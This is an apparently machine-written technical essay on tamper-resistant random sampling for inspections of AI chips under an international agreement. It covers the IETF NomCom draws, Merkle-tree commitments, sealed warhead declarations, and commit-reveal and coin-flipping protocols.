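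Publishing H in advance stops both kinds of grinding. If nobody published anything before the draw, Kelsey and colleagues recommend a default timestamp of noon UTC that day, or, if possible, noon on the first of the month. Anyone who uses another time should explain why in advance, such as an audit that has to start right after 17:35. The default is unnecessary if H is public at least a day ahead, but they still advise using it.

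A default timestamp could help with a surprise inspection, where announcing the draw beforehand would warn the operator. The inspector has one pulse that day instead of 1,440 to choose from, and an honest inspector can explain why the draw used that minute.

But it is only a partial remedy. If the operator can influence which day counts, it has 30 noon pulses a month to choose from, and the chance that at least one of them misses all the misused chips is about 93%. With one default pulse a month, there are still 12 a year, and the chance that at least one misses them all is about 66%. The wording of the unpublished statement also isn't fixed, so someone could grind by adding a few spaces to it, without changing the timestamp.

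### When somebody finds an error after the draw

A list of 100,000 serial numbers will probably contain errors. Suppose that the day after the draw, somebody notices that row 52,310 is a chip the operator sold in January. Correcting the list and drawing again would be a mistake.

*Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), published as RFC 3797, describes a yearly draw of the ten voting members of the committee that nominates the leaders of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The organizers publish a numbered list of volunteers, the exact method and the future sources of the random data, and then wait for the data. If they are unsure whether somebody is eligible, they leave the name on the list and keep the numbering unchanged. If the draw picks somebody who turns out to be ineligible, they skip to the next person drawn. Five doubtful names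 can then affect at most five selections, whereas adding or deleting a single entry can change all of them.

In 2006 the committee's chair, Andrew Lange, did not follow this advice. The IETF's call for volunteers had set out the rules well. The random data would be the number of shares traded in 12 named stocks on 15 August, and any stock whose trading was suspended would count as zero. The draw used a list of 69 names, and Lange (2006) published the ten names selected and the full calculation. But the list had come out late, and entry 8 was a sitting member of the Internet Architecture Board, who was not allowed to serve on the committee.

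The draw had not picked entry 8, even as one of the six reserves, so under RFC 3797 the error would not have changed the result. Lange instead announced on 30 August that he would delete the name and draw again, using the shares traded on 31 August. Only two of the original ten kept their places in the second draw, about what chance alone would produce.

Deleting the name without drawing new random data would also have changed the result. The method divides a large number by the length of the list and uses the remainder to pick an entry. For the first pick on 15 August, dividing by 69 leaves a remainder of 8, which selects entry 9. Dividing the same number by 68 leaves 22, which selects entry 23 on the shortened list, the person who had been entry 24.

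The rerun set off a long argument. Brian Carpenter, who chaired the IETF, wrote in the IETF thread that he had advised a reset because it was the only way to be certain the selection was unbiased. Eastlake replied that this was the exact opposite of the published guidance. A participant named Henrik pointed out that if an ineligible name justifies a redraw, a chair can include one on purpose and call for a redraw whenever the result is disappointing. He stressed that he did not suspect foul play. Still, Carpenter's own job was among those the new committee would review, which shows why it is unwise to leave such decisions to anyone's discretion.

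John Klensin raised the statistical objection that choosing whether to keep or replace a sample introduces bias once the person choosing has seen it. A second sample is unbiased if someone decides to draw it before anyone has seen the first.

The list's late publication was a better argument for the rerun than the ineligible name. In a message that Farber (2006) forwarded, Jeffrey Hutzelman noted that the list had appeared too late for anyone to challenge it before the random data were available. He had considered asking for a rerun for that reason even before the error was found. According to a message in IETF's *Adjusting the Nomcom process* (2006), the delay meant that somebody could have added the ineligible name after seeing the data, to change the outcome. Keeping the result would have left that suspicion in place, deleting the name would have let the list's compiler choose between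 two outcomes, and rerunning gave the compiler a second chance.

Hutzelman seems right that the first draw was defective, and Klensin seems right that by 30 August it was too late to repair it cleanly. Eastlake blamed a human error in the timing of the announcements, not the random source. In a chip draw, the parties can avoid this dilemma by checking the timing before the pulse. At 11:59 on 15 March, anyone can see whether H is public. If it isn't, the draw is called off before anybody knows the result and moves to the next date under a rule the parties agreed in advance. If H is public, the result stands, and **inspectors skip bad entries but never repeat the draw**.

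If a chip in the sample is a bad entry, the inspector takes the first reserve. The IETF used the same method in 2015, when one of the ten people selected could not serve. The chair announced a "re-run", but IETF's *Nomcom 2015* (2015) shows that he meant running the same program with the same seeds and taking the eleventh name.

The rules should also limit skipping, because an operator has a reason to get its misused chips declared errors. If it could get two of them struck off after seeing the sample, its chance of escape would rise from 8.6% to about 55%. An entry should therefore count as bad only if it was already wrong on the date of the list, and the inspector should have evidence of this beyond the operator's word, such as a dated sales record that the buyer confirms. A chip that the operator says broke down last week is not a bad entry. In a proposed update to RFC 3797 that later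 expired, Eastlake (2024) recommended announcing each person struck off and the reason, and the same practice would suit chips.

A chip missing from the list is a harder case. Under RFC 3797, anyone who complains after the deadline about being left off is automatically refused. Under the IETF's more lenient *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025), a valid complaint from a missing volunteer after the first seeds were known would lead to new seeds and a delay. That rule would be dangerous for chips, because an operator could leave one off the list and reveal it to force a new draw whenever the first went badly. It is safer to keep the result and let inspectors open the missing chip in addition to the 60.

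Both sides should find most errors before the draw if the schedule leaves time to look for them. The IETF's current rules call for publishing the list and the method at least a week before the selection, and they require random data that nobody can know until that day. In 2025, some of the planned seeds would still have appeared before the deadline for challenging the list. After complaints, the chair moved all of them to later dates (IETF, *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process*, 2025). For the chips, the operator could file a draft list on 1 March, and both sides could correct it until 8 March. They would then sign the final version and publish H that day, a week before the pulse.

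## Sealing confidential declarations and opening them by sample

Inspectors and an operator can correct a draft list together only if the inspectors can read it, and the operator may refuse to show it. A rival could learn from the full list how many accelerators the operator has, and from the usage records what it is doing with them. The operator can instead *seal* its declaration by committing to every entry before the draw, then open only the 60 entries drawn. Researchers developed this method for nuclear warheads, where an attacker could use a leaked list to choose targets.

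### A Merkle tree over four chips

A *Merkle tree* commits its owner to a long list through a single value. Suppose an operator has four chips with serial numbers A, B, C and D. It picks a fresh 256-bit secret for each chip and computes four hashes, the leaves of the tree:

leaf 1 = hash(secret 1, row 1, A)

leaf 2 = hash(secret 2, row 2, B)

leaf 3 = hash(secret 3, row 3, C)

leaf 4 = hash(secret 4, row 4, D)

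It then hashes the leaves in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

left = hash(leaf 1, leaf 2)

right = hash(leaf 3, leaf 4)

root = hash(left, right)

The operator publishes the root, which goes into the committing statement in place of the list's own hash, and keeps everything else to itself.

Suppose the draw picks row 3. The operator hands over secret 3 and serial number C, along with two hashes, leaf 4 and "left", which together are called the *path*. The inspector computes leaf 3 from the opened entry, combines it with leaf 4 to get "right", and combines "right" with "left" to get a root. If this matches the published root, chip C was in row 3 when the operator published the root, because nobody can feasibly find a different entry that leads to the same root.

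The path includes leaf 4, although the draw did not pick chip D, so every entry needs its own secret. Serial numbers follow patterns, and without secret 4 the inspector could work out D's serial number by hashing every candidate and comparing the results with leaf 4.

The row number in each leaf stops the operator from answering a request for row 3 with a clean chip from row 1. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking AI training runs, uses the same precaution for pieces of a model and its training data. The operator can also put the hash of a chip's usage record in the chip's entry, so that one opening identifies both the chip and its usage record.

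Doubling the list adds only one hash to the path. Sixteen levels hold up to 65,536 entries and seventeen hold up to 131,072, so the path for one chip among 100,000 has 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. Opening all 60 sampled entries takes at most 60 × 17 = 1,020 hashes, about 33 kilobytes.

The operator could skip the tree and publish all 100,000 leaves, which would take only 3.2 megabytes. The tree is more useful for usage records. If every chip sealed one record an hour, a year would produce 876 million leaves, or 28 gigabytes, but the path to any one leaf would be only 30 hashes long.

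An operator could also claim to have lost the secret for a row. The rules should count any row that does not open as a misused chip. Otherwise the operator would claim to have lost the secrets for the two or three misused chips in the sample and open the rest.

### Sealed warhead declarations

A committee of American scientists set out the basic scheme in the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005). States would share detailed warhead data only after they had come to trust each other, but that trust depended partly on sharing the data. The committee proposed that they exchange the data early, in sealed form:

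1. Both sides agree on a format with one record per weapon, giving its serial number, type, date of assembly, location and status, plus a long string of random characters.
2. The owner hashes each record and hands over all the hashes.
3. Later, the other side picks some of the hashes and asks for the records behind them.
4. The owner supplies those records, and the other side hashes them and compares the results.
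5. Inspectors visit the weapons to see whether the records are accurate.

The inspecting side picks the entries, and the committee recommended small random samples. At a storage site, for example, inspectors could randomly select some hashes, request the records and then ask to see the matching weapons. The committee left the details of selection to "agreed rules", so unless those rules provide a check, the owner has to trust that the inspectors chose at random.

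The National Research Council also suggested that a state could hide the size of its stockpile by adding dummy records. For chips, this would dilute the sample. If 100,000 of the 200,000 rows were dummies, 60 picks would have a 30% chance of missing all 4,000 misused chips, up from 8.6% without dummies. To avoid this, the selection program would have to keep drawing until it had picked 60 real chips.

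In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten replaced the stack of hashes with a Merkle tree and applied the scheme to North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear and missile sites at the start of talks, and North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would be used to plan a preventive attack. Under the scheme, North Korean diplomats could instead bring a single hash of the declaration, written on a piece of paper.

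Philippe and colleagues laid a grid over a map of the whole country, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude, roughly a mile apart, which gives 151,200 points. Each point's coordinates, written as 18 binary digits, determine its leaf in the tree. Each leaf contains a commitment either to information about a site or to nothing, and an outsider can't tell which. They expected only 100 to 200 leaves to correspond to sites.

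Each site's entry has layers. The outer layer gives the facility's type, coordinates and status, along with the hash of an inner layer, which lists the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea could open the outer layer early in the talks and the inner one just before an inspection. The entry also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it. A chip operator could use layers in the same way to show that a chip exists before showing what it did.

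The scheme does not settle who picks the sites. Philippe and colleagues wrote that random selection would give the United States more confidence, but that North Korea might prefer its own order, starting with sites that are already known or less sensitive. The host's order may suit a negotiation in which each side makes one concession at a time, but it would be useless as a sample, because an operator who chose which 60 chips to open would choose clean ones.

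### Warhead passports and data challenges

Warheads move and need maintenance, so a single declaration soon goes out of date. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a sealed history for each warhead, called a passport. Whenever something happens to the warhead, its owner writes an update with fields such as time, place, status, operation and personnel. The owner seals each field with a separate secret, builds a small Merkle tree over the fields and sends the root to the other side. One field contains the root of the previous update, so the owner cannot rewrite an old update without breaking the chain.

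The owner derives all the secrets from one master key. If chip operators had to do the same, they would struggle to convince anyone that they had lost the secret for only one row.

At agreed intervals, each side may issue *data challenges*. The challenger names an update and the fields it wants to see, and the owner reveals those fields with their paths. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, Russia asks for the location and operation in a particular American update, and learns that it records maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas. The United States also opens the link to the previous update. Because the treaty's rules limit what can come before maintenance, Russia can work out the previous update's location and status even though that update is still sealed. A chip operator that chained its usage records would have to allow for similar leaks.

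The challenger chooses the updates rather than drawing them at random. Brown (2023), in *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System*, reports that the project team's leader, William Moon, compared data challenges to the board game Battleship, in which each answer helps a player aim the next shot. Even old intelligence would be useful, and the challenger would not have to reveal what it knew. The team left the number and frequency of challenges to negotiation. It demonstrated the system in December 2022 to 25 people from the White House, government departments, national laboratories and elsewhere.

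Such challenges, like an inspector's own picks, work best when the challenger already has some information about where to look. The cryptography would also allow a treaty to add random challenges.

### Pairing hash functions that rivals trust

All these designs depend on the hash function. If an owner can find a *collision*, meaning two different records with the same hash, it can commit to both and later open whichever is more convenient. In 2005, a National Research Council committee used SHA-1 as its example of a hash function, which then had no publicly known flaw that the committee considered relevant. By 2017, researchers had produced two different PDF documents with the same SHA-1 hash. As a safeguard, the committee had suggested joining the outputs of two or three hash functions.

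Perry and Zhukov used this safeguard to solve a political problem as well. The United States and Russia each suspect that the other's standard might have a hidden weakness, so the passports use both:

H(x) = SHA-256(x) followed by GOST(x),

where GOST is a Russian standard hash function. To swap one record for another, a cheat would need two records that collide under both functions at once. An agreement between the United States and China could pair SHA-256 with the Chinese standard SM3.

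Joining the outputs this way protects the inspector better than the owner. It prevents the owner from swapping records as long as one function is sound, but the inspector sees both outputs, so if either function leaks information about a record, the inspector can get it. Philippe and colleagues point to more complex combinations that also keep records secret as long as one of the functions does.

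Sealing declarations and opening a sample of them takes little computation with plain commitments. In tests, sealing an update took 0.16 seconds, so one machine could seal an update for each of 100,000 chips in under five hours. But Perry and Zhukov also attach a *zero-knowledge proof* to each update, which shows that the hidden data follow the treaty's rules without revealing them. Each proof took about 37 minutes. A daily proof for every chip would require about 2,600 such machines running around the clock, though hash functions designed for these proofs would greatly reduce the computation.

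### A public draw of an empty missile silo

*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), written for UNIDIR, describes a method designed for a state to use alone, without a treaty or inspectors. A public random number picks which entry to open. In the paper's example, a state has 300 missile silos and promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. Every six months it shows the world one empty silo. It can't publish a list of the empty silos because it doesn't want to reveal where its missiles are.

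The procedure runs as follows, with the values from their worked example:

1. The state publishes the identifiers and coordinates of all 300 silos.
2. It writes a confidential, numbered list of 200 empty silos and adds a random number to each line. Line 138 is "Silo D-96\*8096460246" and line 142 is "Silo E-15\*5294817063".
3. It hashes each line with SHA-256 and publishes the 200 hashes in order. The hash of line 138 begins with 9967533a and that of line 142 with f30c7150.
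4. It sets the demonstration for 18 June 2025 and the draw for 19:30 UTC the day before.
5. At 19:30 the University of Chile's randomness beacon publishes a 512-bit number. Anyone can divide its first 32 bits by 200, take the remainder and add 1, which gives 142. The next 32 bits give 138 in the same way.
6. The state reveals lines 142 and 138, and anyone can hash them and compare the results with the published hashes.
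7. The last bit of the beacon's number decides between the two. An even number selects the lower line and an odd number the higher. Here it is even, so the state must show silo D-96.
8. On 18 June the state opens silo D-96.

Patton and Podvig based the interval between the draw and the demonstration on how long cheating would take. Removing the front section of a missile, which holds the warheads, takes at least several hours, and removing the rest takes several more. They judged that a day's notice is too short for a state to empty a loaded silo.

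Outsiders then need proof that the silo is empty. Satellites may not see to the bottom even with the cover open, but leaving it open may be enough, since a state is very unlikely to expose a missile and its warheads to the weather for long. Alternatively, the state could livestream the opening. A live radio broadcast in the background would prove the time, and a pattern painted beside the silo, which satellites could photograph later, would confirm the place. Patton and Podvig outlined a field test, ideally at one of the 50 American silos that hold no missile.

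If the state cheats by loading 150 silos, only 150 are empty, so 50 of the 200 sealed lines must be false. If those lines name loaded silos, each draw has a 25% chance of selecting one for the demonstration. To avoid being caught, the state would have to unload 50 missiles before every demonstration and reload them afterwards. Patton and Podvig doubt that it could hide these 100 operations every six months. If it took the risk instead, it would have about a 32% chance of going undetected for two years.

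The state could cheat more easily by listing 50 of its empty silos twice. Every silo the draw selects would then really be empty. The procedure opens two lines to catch this, since an honest list never repeats a silo. Patton and Podvig acknowledge that the chance of catching a duplicate this way is small. With 50 duplicates, it is one in 400 per draw. Evidence could build up over many draws from the same list, but the state may issue a new list whenever it likes.

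The procedure needs two fixes before anyone uses it. The random numbers in the worked example have only ten digits, so someone with a graphics card could try every number with all 300 silo names in a few minutes and uncover the whole list. A real list needs much longer random numbers. The procedure also lacks a rule for when the beacon's number gives the same line twice, which has a one in 200 chance of happening.

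### What carries over to chips

The steps would follow the same order for chips, but the program would select 60 rows instead of two, and a single root could replace the published list of hashes. Monthly draws of 60 would also reveal little of the declaration, opening at most 720 of its 100,000 entries in a year. The silo procedure reveals two lines every six months, or nearly 40 of the 200 in a decade.

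Duplicate entries are a serious problem for chips. An operator could leave its 4,000 misused chips off a sealed list and enter 4,000 clean chips twice, keeping the total at 100,000. A sample of 60 would have only about a 0.14% chance of including both copies of any chip. The simplest remedy is to combine an open list with a sealed one, as the UNIDIR design does. The operator shows inspectors all the serial numbers and seals only the usage records, one for each serial number. Inspectors can then find duplicates by sorting the serial numbers.

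If the serial numbers are too sensitive to show, the operator can seal a second tree in which each chip's serial number determines its leaf, as the coordinates do in the North Korean scheme. The leaf contains the chip's row number. Whenever the draw picks a row, the operator opens both the row and the chip's leaf, and the two must agree. If a chip is listed in rows 9 and 417, its single leaf can contain only one of those row numbers, so the other row fails the check if the draw picks it. With 4,000 such false rows, the chance of catching the operator is back to 91%.

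A fully sealed list also prevents inspectors from looking for mistakes before the draw. More bad entries will therefore be discovered afterwards, so the rules on reserves and proof of error will matter more.

The day's notice is too long for physical checks of AI chips, because technicians can swap an accelerator much faster than a crew can unload a missile.

The operator also needs inspectors, because a misused chip looks exactly like a properly used one, whereas anyone can recognize an open silo in a satellite image. A livestream could show the chip's serial number, but someone the other side trusts still has to read the usage record and compare it with the chip.

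### False entries and missing chips

**A commitment shows that the operator has not changed its declaration since sealing it, but not that the declaration was true or complete.** If the operator writes "idle" in the usage records of all 4,000 misused chips before sealing them, every entry will still open correctly. Perry and Zhukov's proofs have the same limit, because a false update passes if it follows all the rules. They rely on each country having its own reasons to keep accurate records, since a state that kept false ones could lose track of real warheads.

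Inspectors can expose a false entry only by comparing it with something else. They can check the chip's own log or, as Scher and Thiergart describe, rerun part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. That data center could be limited to reporting whether the results match, but it would need access to the operator's code. Inspectors could also compare the entry with hashes of network traffic at the operator's data center, such as those described in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues' *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). As with the warhead counts under New START, the operator has to commit to its entries before the draw.

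If the operator leaves the 4,000 misused chips off the list, no draw can select them. Moon acknowledged the same gap in the passport system, which tracks only declared warheads, though he thought a separate system for secret ones would be hard to run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises a similar concern about operators that delete or hide the certificates recording what their chips did, and lists separate checks for undeclared computing.

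Under the North Korean scheme, if the United States suspected a site, it could send the site's coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the leaf for those coordinates to show whether it had declared the site. If North Korea had not declared it, a special inspection would follow. With a tree arranged by serial number, inspectors could check a chip they had found in a sales record or on a rack in the same way. The operator could not add the chip to the list after being asked about it, but inspectors would have to find the chip first.

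## Drawing a random number between operator and inspector

In the missile silo scheme, the random number comes from a university in Chile. Two rivals who cannot agree on an outsider to trust can generate the seed themselves by exchanging messages. Each side contributes a random value, and the seed depends on both. The order of the messages matters because the side that learns the result first can refuse to finish.

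### Blum's coin flip by telephone

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and have to decide by phone who gets the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice flips a coin, he has to trust her report of how it landed.

In Blum's simplest solution, Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x), where f is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Bob guesses whether x is even or odd. Alice then sends x, and Bob checks that it produces the value he received earlier. A correct guess counts as heads and a wrong one as tails. Alice cannot change x after hearing the guess, and Bob cannot work out x before making it.

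This needs a function that hides even whether x is odd, and Blum was not sure that such functions exist. The full version therefore uses the remainders of square numbers after division by a 160-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Each such remainder has square roots of two kinds, in equal numbers, and Bob guesses which kind Alice started from. Alice could cheat if she found the two primes. Blum estimated that a thousand Cray-1 supercomputers could not find them in five years, and he allowed disputes to be taken to court only within that time. Numbers of that size are now easy to factor, and current protocols use hash commitments.

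### Commit-reveal in six steps

Only Alice commits in Blum's protocol. In the two-sided version, which cryptographers call *commit-reveal*, both parties do:

1. Choose. The inspector picks a random 256-bit value x and the operator picks a random 256-bit value y. Each also picks a random secret.
2. Commit. Each computes hash(own name, H, secret, value), where H is the hash of the committing statement.
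3. Exchange. They swap these commitments, send copies to outsiders, and go no further until both have arrived.
4. Open. Each sends its secret and its value.
5. Check. Each recomputes the other's commitment.
6. Combine. Anyone can now compute seed = hash(H, x, y).

The names in step 2 prevent the operator from copying the inspector's commitment. Without them, the operator could send the inspector's commitment back as its own, wait for the inspector to open it, and repeat the same opening. Both values would then be identical. If the parties combined them with XOR, a bit-by-bit addition without carrying, the result would always be zero, so the operator would know the seed from the start. H ties the commitments to this draw, so nobody can reuse an old one.

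One honest party is enough to make the result unpredictable. Suppose the parties draw a number from 0 to 99 by adding their values and keeping the last two digits. The operator commits to 37. If the inspector picks its value at random, all 100 results are equally likely, as they would be for any other value the operator picked. The same is true if the operator is the honest one. Both cases assume that the honest party's random numbers are good. Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, points out that a joint draw is no better than the participants' own random number generators.

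Although both sides eventually publish their values, they need the commitments so that neither can choose its value after seeing the other's. Without them, if the operator sends 37, an inspector who wants the total to be 50 can answer 13. Choi, Manoj and Bonneau note in *SoK*, their survey of such protocols, that the last sender can force any total by subtracting what the others have sent.

Hashing the values together instead of adding them makes this harder but does not prevent it. The last sender can't work backwards from the sample it wants, so it has to try one value after another. An operator that sends last still needs only about 12 tries to get a clean sample. An inspector that sends last needs about 1,700 tries to include one particular chip and about five billion to include three, which a graphics card could try in minutes.

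### The last-revealer problem

A commitment prevents a party from changing its value, but not from refusing to reveal it. Whichever side opens second in step 4 can compute the seed and all 60 serial numbers before deciding whether to open its own value. If it dislikes the sample, it can claim that its server has crashed. Choi and colleagues call this the last-revealer attack, and observe that nobody can tell it apart from an honest participant going offline.

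The damage depends on what the rules do next. Suppose they call for a fresh draw. If a single draw gives the refuser what it wants with probability p, then up to k fresh draws raise its chance to

1 − (1 − p)^(k+1).

| Fresh draws available | Operator avoids all 4,000 misused chips | Inspector gets one particular chip | Inspector gets at least one chip from a cluster of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6% | 0.06% | 5.8% |
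| 1 | 17% | 0.12% | 11% |
| 4 | 36% | 0.30% | 26% |
| 9 | 59% | 0.60% | 45% |

With nine retries, the operator is more likely than not to escape detection. An inspector who wants one particular chip has less than a 1% chance of drawing it, even with nine retries.

An inspector who would be happy with any chip from a competitor's most valuable cluster can use repeated retries to get access to one or two of those chips, which an honest draw could also have selected. An operator gains more from retries because it can escape the whole inspection. The operator also knows which chips it misused, so it can recognize a favorable sample at once, while an honest but overzealous inspector can't tell which samples to reject.

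### Giving the inspector the last move

Since somebody has to learn the result first, it should be the inspector. The draw then needs only three messages:

1. The inspector publishes a commitment to x.
2. The operator replies with y, in the open.
3. The inspector opens x, and everyone computes the seed.

Blum used the same order, with Alice in the inspector's role. The operator can refuse at step 2, but it knows nothing about the sample at that point, so a fresh draw would leave its chance of escape at 8.6%. Refusing would only delay the inspection, and the rules can treat a missed deadline at step 2 as an open refusal to be inspected.

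The operator could still try to steal x, which sits on the inspector's computer between steps 1 and 3. It would then need to test only about twelve values of y to find one that gives a clean sample, and the published record would look perfect. Adding a fourth message prevents this. The operator commits to y first, and the inspector then generates x and commits to it. The operator opens y, and the inspector opens x last. An operator that steals x can no longer change y. It can only refuse to open y, which everybody would see.

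*An inspector who colludes* is harder to stop. If the inspector tells the operator x in advance, the two can pick a clean sample together in the same twelve tries, then follow every step correctly. A draw between two parties cannot protect a third country when both collude. The third country can protect itself by contributing a value, because one honest contributor is enough. It should commit to its value before the operator replies and open it before the inspector opens x. A pulse from a randomness beacon could replace this value if the third country trusts the beacon.

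In a subtler form of collusion, a bribed inspector who knows which chips the operator misused could open x only when the sample is clean, and otherwise report a technical fault. One such fault a year would look innocent and raise the operator's chance of escape to 17%. A hostile inspector trying to reach a chip in a valuable cluster would use the same method, but would need several cancellations, which people would notice.

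The agreement can remove the benefit by counting a late opening as valid. If the inspector's computer fails on Monday and the inspector recovers x on Thursday, Monday's sample stands. The inspector can then delay the draw but can replace it only by claiming that x is permanently lost. Such claims should be rare, because x and its secret total 64 bytes and can be written on a slip of paper kept in a safe. The rules could let another inspecting body lead the next draw after any such claim.

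### Cleve's limit on fair coin flips

A cleverer exchange of messages would not get rid of the last move. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved this for two parties who exchange messages for r rounds, one message each way per round, and then each output a bit (heads or tails). If one party quits, the other still has to output something. Suppose that when both are honest, their bits agree with probability at least ½ + ε. Then one of the parties has an efficient way to cheat that biases the other's bit by at least

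ε / (4r + 1),

where the bias is how far the probability of heads ends up from ½. If honest parties always agree, ε is ½ and the limit becomes 1/(8r + 2). That is about 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds and 0.12 for a hundred. More rounds can shrink the bias, but no number of rounds removes it.

The proof needs only cheaters who follow the protocol until they quit. At every stage, each party can compute the bit it would output if the other quit at that moment. The two parties' bits are independent before the first message and usually agree at the end, so somewhere in between, one party must learn something before the other. Cleve's cheater follows the protocol up to some round, computes its own bit, and uses it to decide whether to quit immediately or one round later. There are 4r + 1 cheaters of roughly this kind, and the biases they cause average at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one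 of them biases the result by at least that much.

Cleve also gave a protocol in which the parties take turns flipping r coins and use the majority result. A party that quits can change the balance by at most one coin, so the bias is at most on the order of 1/√r. Haitner and Tsfadia (2017) report in *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* that this remained the best known bound for more than two decades, until Moran and colleagues improved on it for two parties in 2009.

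The limit also applies to larger groups if at least half of the members may cheat. An operator and an inspector who distrust each other are exactly at that threshold, because each must assume that the other, half of the pair, may cheat.

But Cleve's theorem depends on conditions that an inspection agreement can change. It assumes that a cheater faces no penalty for quitting, but an agreement can impose one. It also assumes that the cheater has time to compute its bit before its next message is due, and that cheaters make up half of the group, which is no longer true if enough honest outsiders take part. Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues (2026) note that protocols that only need to make cheating unattractive, rather than impossible, can sometimes avoid such limits.

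### Punishing a refusal

Blum relied on a judge. Alice and Bob sign their messages, and if either stops halfway, the judge collects the messages and makes them finish. Blum explains in a footnote that this is necessary because someone who dislikes the result might lie about the exchange. Alice might claim that Bob never sent his guess, or Bob might claim that Alice never sent x.

Rival states have no such court, but they can agree in advance that a party which fails to open by the deadline has failed the inspection. An operator that opens last then does no better by staying silent than by revealing a sample full of misused chips. Genuine breakdowns are less of a concern than when the operator's server runs the entire draw, because the operator only has to deliver 64 bytes. It can keep copies in several places and, if every network is down, read the bytes out over the telephone as 128 characters.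 If the operator has a day to do this, genuine breakdowns should very rarely make it miss the deadline.

This rule cannot be applied directly to an inspector who opens last, because an inspector cannot fail its own inspection. The inspector could instead lose the right to hand-pick some of its chips that year, which would deter a hostile inspector but do little to deter a bribed one.

In a milder version, both sides put down a deposit, and a party that does not open forfeits its deposit, D. Suppose a fresh draw has probability p of giving the refusing party a result worth G to it. After seeing a bad sample, that party can accept it and gain nothing, or forfeit D for a fresh draw worth p × G on average. **Refusing is worthwhile only if p × G is greater than D.** This holds even with unlimited retries, because the party faces the same choice after each bad sample.

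If escape is worth $1 billion to the operator, the deposit must be more than $86 million. If one particular chip is worth $1 billion to the inspector, a deposit of $600,000 is enough. Bonneau likewise suggests that penalties may work for improbable outcomes, but the formula on the slide has its ratio upside down, so it would require the largest deposits for those outcomes.

Deposits are hard to set because G is hard to estimate. A state running a forbidden training program may value it more than any deposit it would agree to make, and escaping inspection also spares it the treaty's consequences for being caught. Bonneau reports that withholding a value on the Ethereum blockchain can be profitable even though the participant loses a block reward. Deposits also penalize honest parties for accidents. With an $86 million deposit and a 1% chance of a genuine failure, each draw costs an honest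 operator $860,000 on average. Counting refusal as a failed inspection seems better suited to states, and deposits to companies whose gains someone can estimate.

### Shares held by third parties

The parties can have several outsiders open for a silent inspector instead of punishing the silence. Before the draw, the inspector splits x and its secret into *shares* and gives one to each outsider. If the inspector does not open in time, the outsiders combine their shares to recover and reveal both.

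A straight line shows how this works. Say the value to protect is 7. The inspector draws a line that has height 7 at position zero and rises by 5 at each step, and gives three outsiders its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22. Any two of them can draw the line and follow it back to 7. One outsider alone can draw a line through a single point to any value at all. (Real schemes calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing, and use curves instead of lines when three or more holders have to cooperate.)

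The inspector could hand out false shares. To show that the shares are valid, it can encrypt each one for its holder and publish a proof that they are all consistent, which anyone can check before the operator replies. *SoK* (Raikwar and Gligoroski, 2022) describes several protocols that use such publicly verifiable shares. In one of them, HydRand, a different participant leads each round, and the others reconstruct the leader's value if the leader stays silent.

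The drawback is that the holders could also combine their shares too early. Suppose there are five holders and any three can open x. If the operator gets three of them to cooperate before it sends y, it can choose the sample. The inspector could again withhold x after seeing y if it got three holders to stay silent. One workable arrangement would let each side name two holders and require both to agree on the fifth. Neither side's two holders could then open x early or block its recovery by themselves, but they could if the fifth joined them.

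Recovering x from shares also deals with the bribed inspector who reports faults, because the holders open x even if the inspector objects. Only the inspector's value needs to be split into shares, because the operator replies publicly.

### A random reveal order

*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) tries to keep a cheater from arranging to reveal last. Each participant hashes its value to get an inner commitment, then hashes that to get an outer one. The participants all publish their outer commitments first and then their inner ones, which still hide the values. A hash of the inner commitments sets the order in which participants reveal their values. Participants also put down deposits. A prototype for three participants cost about $4.46 per draw in Ethereum fees.

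A single cheater among ten participants opens last only one time in ten, but with two participants the operator opens last half the time. If the rules allow one fresh draw after a refusal, the operator's chance of escape is about 12.6%, halfway between its chances if it always opened first and if it always opened last. Having the inspector always open last keeps that chance at 8.6% and needs fewer messages.

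The random order has its own last-revealer problem. The participant who opens its inner commitment last can compute the order before anyone else, and can refuse to open it if it doesn't like its place. Lee and Gee rely on the deposits to discourage this, and leave the security proofs and incentive analysis to future work. The method suits a large group of similar participants better than an inspection, where it matters so much which side goes last.

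### Making the result slow to compute

The last revealer has an advantage only because it can compute the result before it has to decide. Lenstra and Wesolowski (2015), in *A random zoo*, proposed a protocol called Unicorn that takes away this time. For a chip draw it could run like this:

1. From 12:00 to 12:10, the operator, the inspector and anyone else who wishes publish random values openly, without commitments.
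2. At 12:10, they hash all the values together with H.
3. Somebody feeds this hash into a function that takes at least an hour to compute.
4. The hash of the output is the seed.

At 12:09 the operator can read every other value, but it would need an hour to work out how its own value affects the sample, so it can do no better than pick at random. Nobody can spoil the draw by staying silent, because it goes ahead with whatever values arrived. One honest value makes the result unpredictable, even if every other contributor colludes. Unlike in plain commit-reveal, extra contributors do no harm, so any country that doubts the two main parties can add its own value.

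The parties have to agree on which values arrived by 12:10. If the operator's message reached the inspector at 12:09:59 and an outsider at 12:10:01, there would be two possible seeds. A single public notice board that timestamps each message would settle this, but both sides would have to trust its clock.

The slow function must be slow for everyone, including a state with a million processors, but its result must be quick to check. Such a function is called a *verifiable delay function*. The usual method is to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N. Each squaring depends on the result of the previous one, so extra machines do not speed up the calculation.

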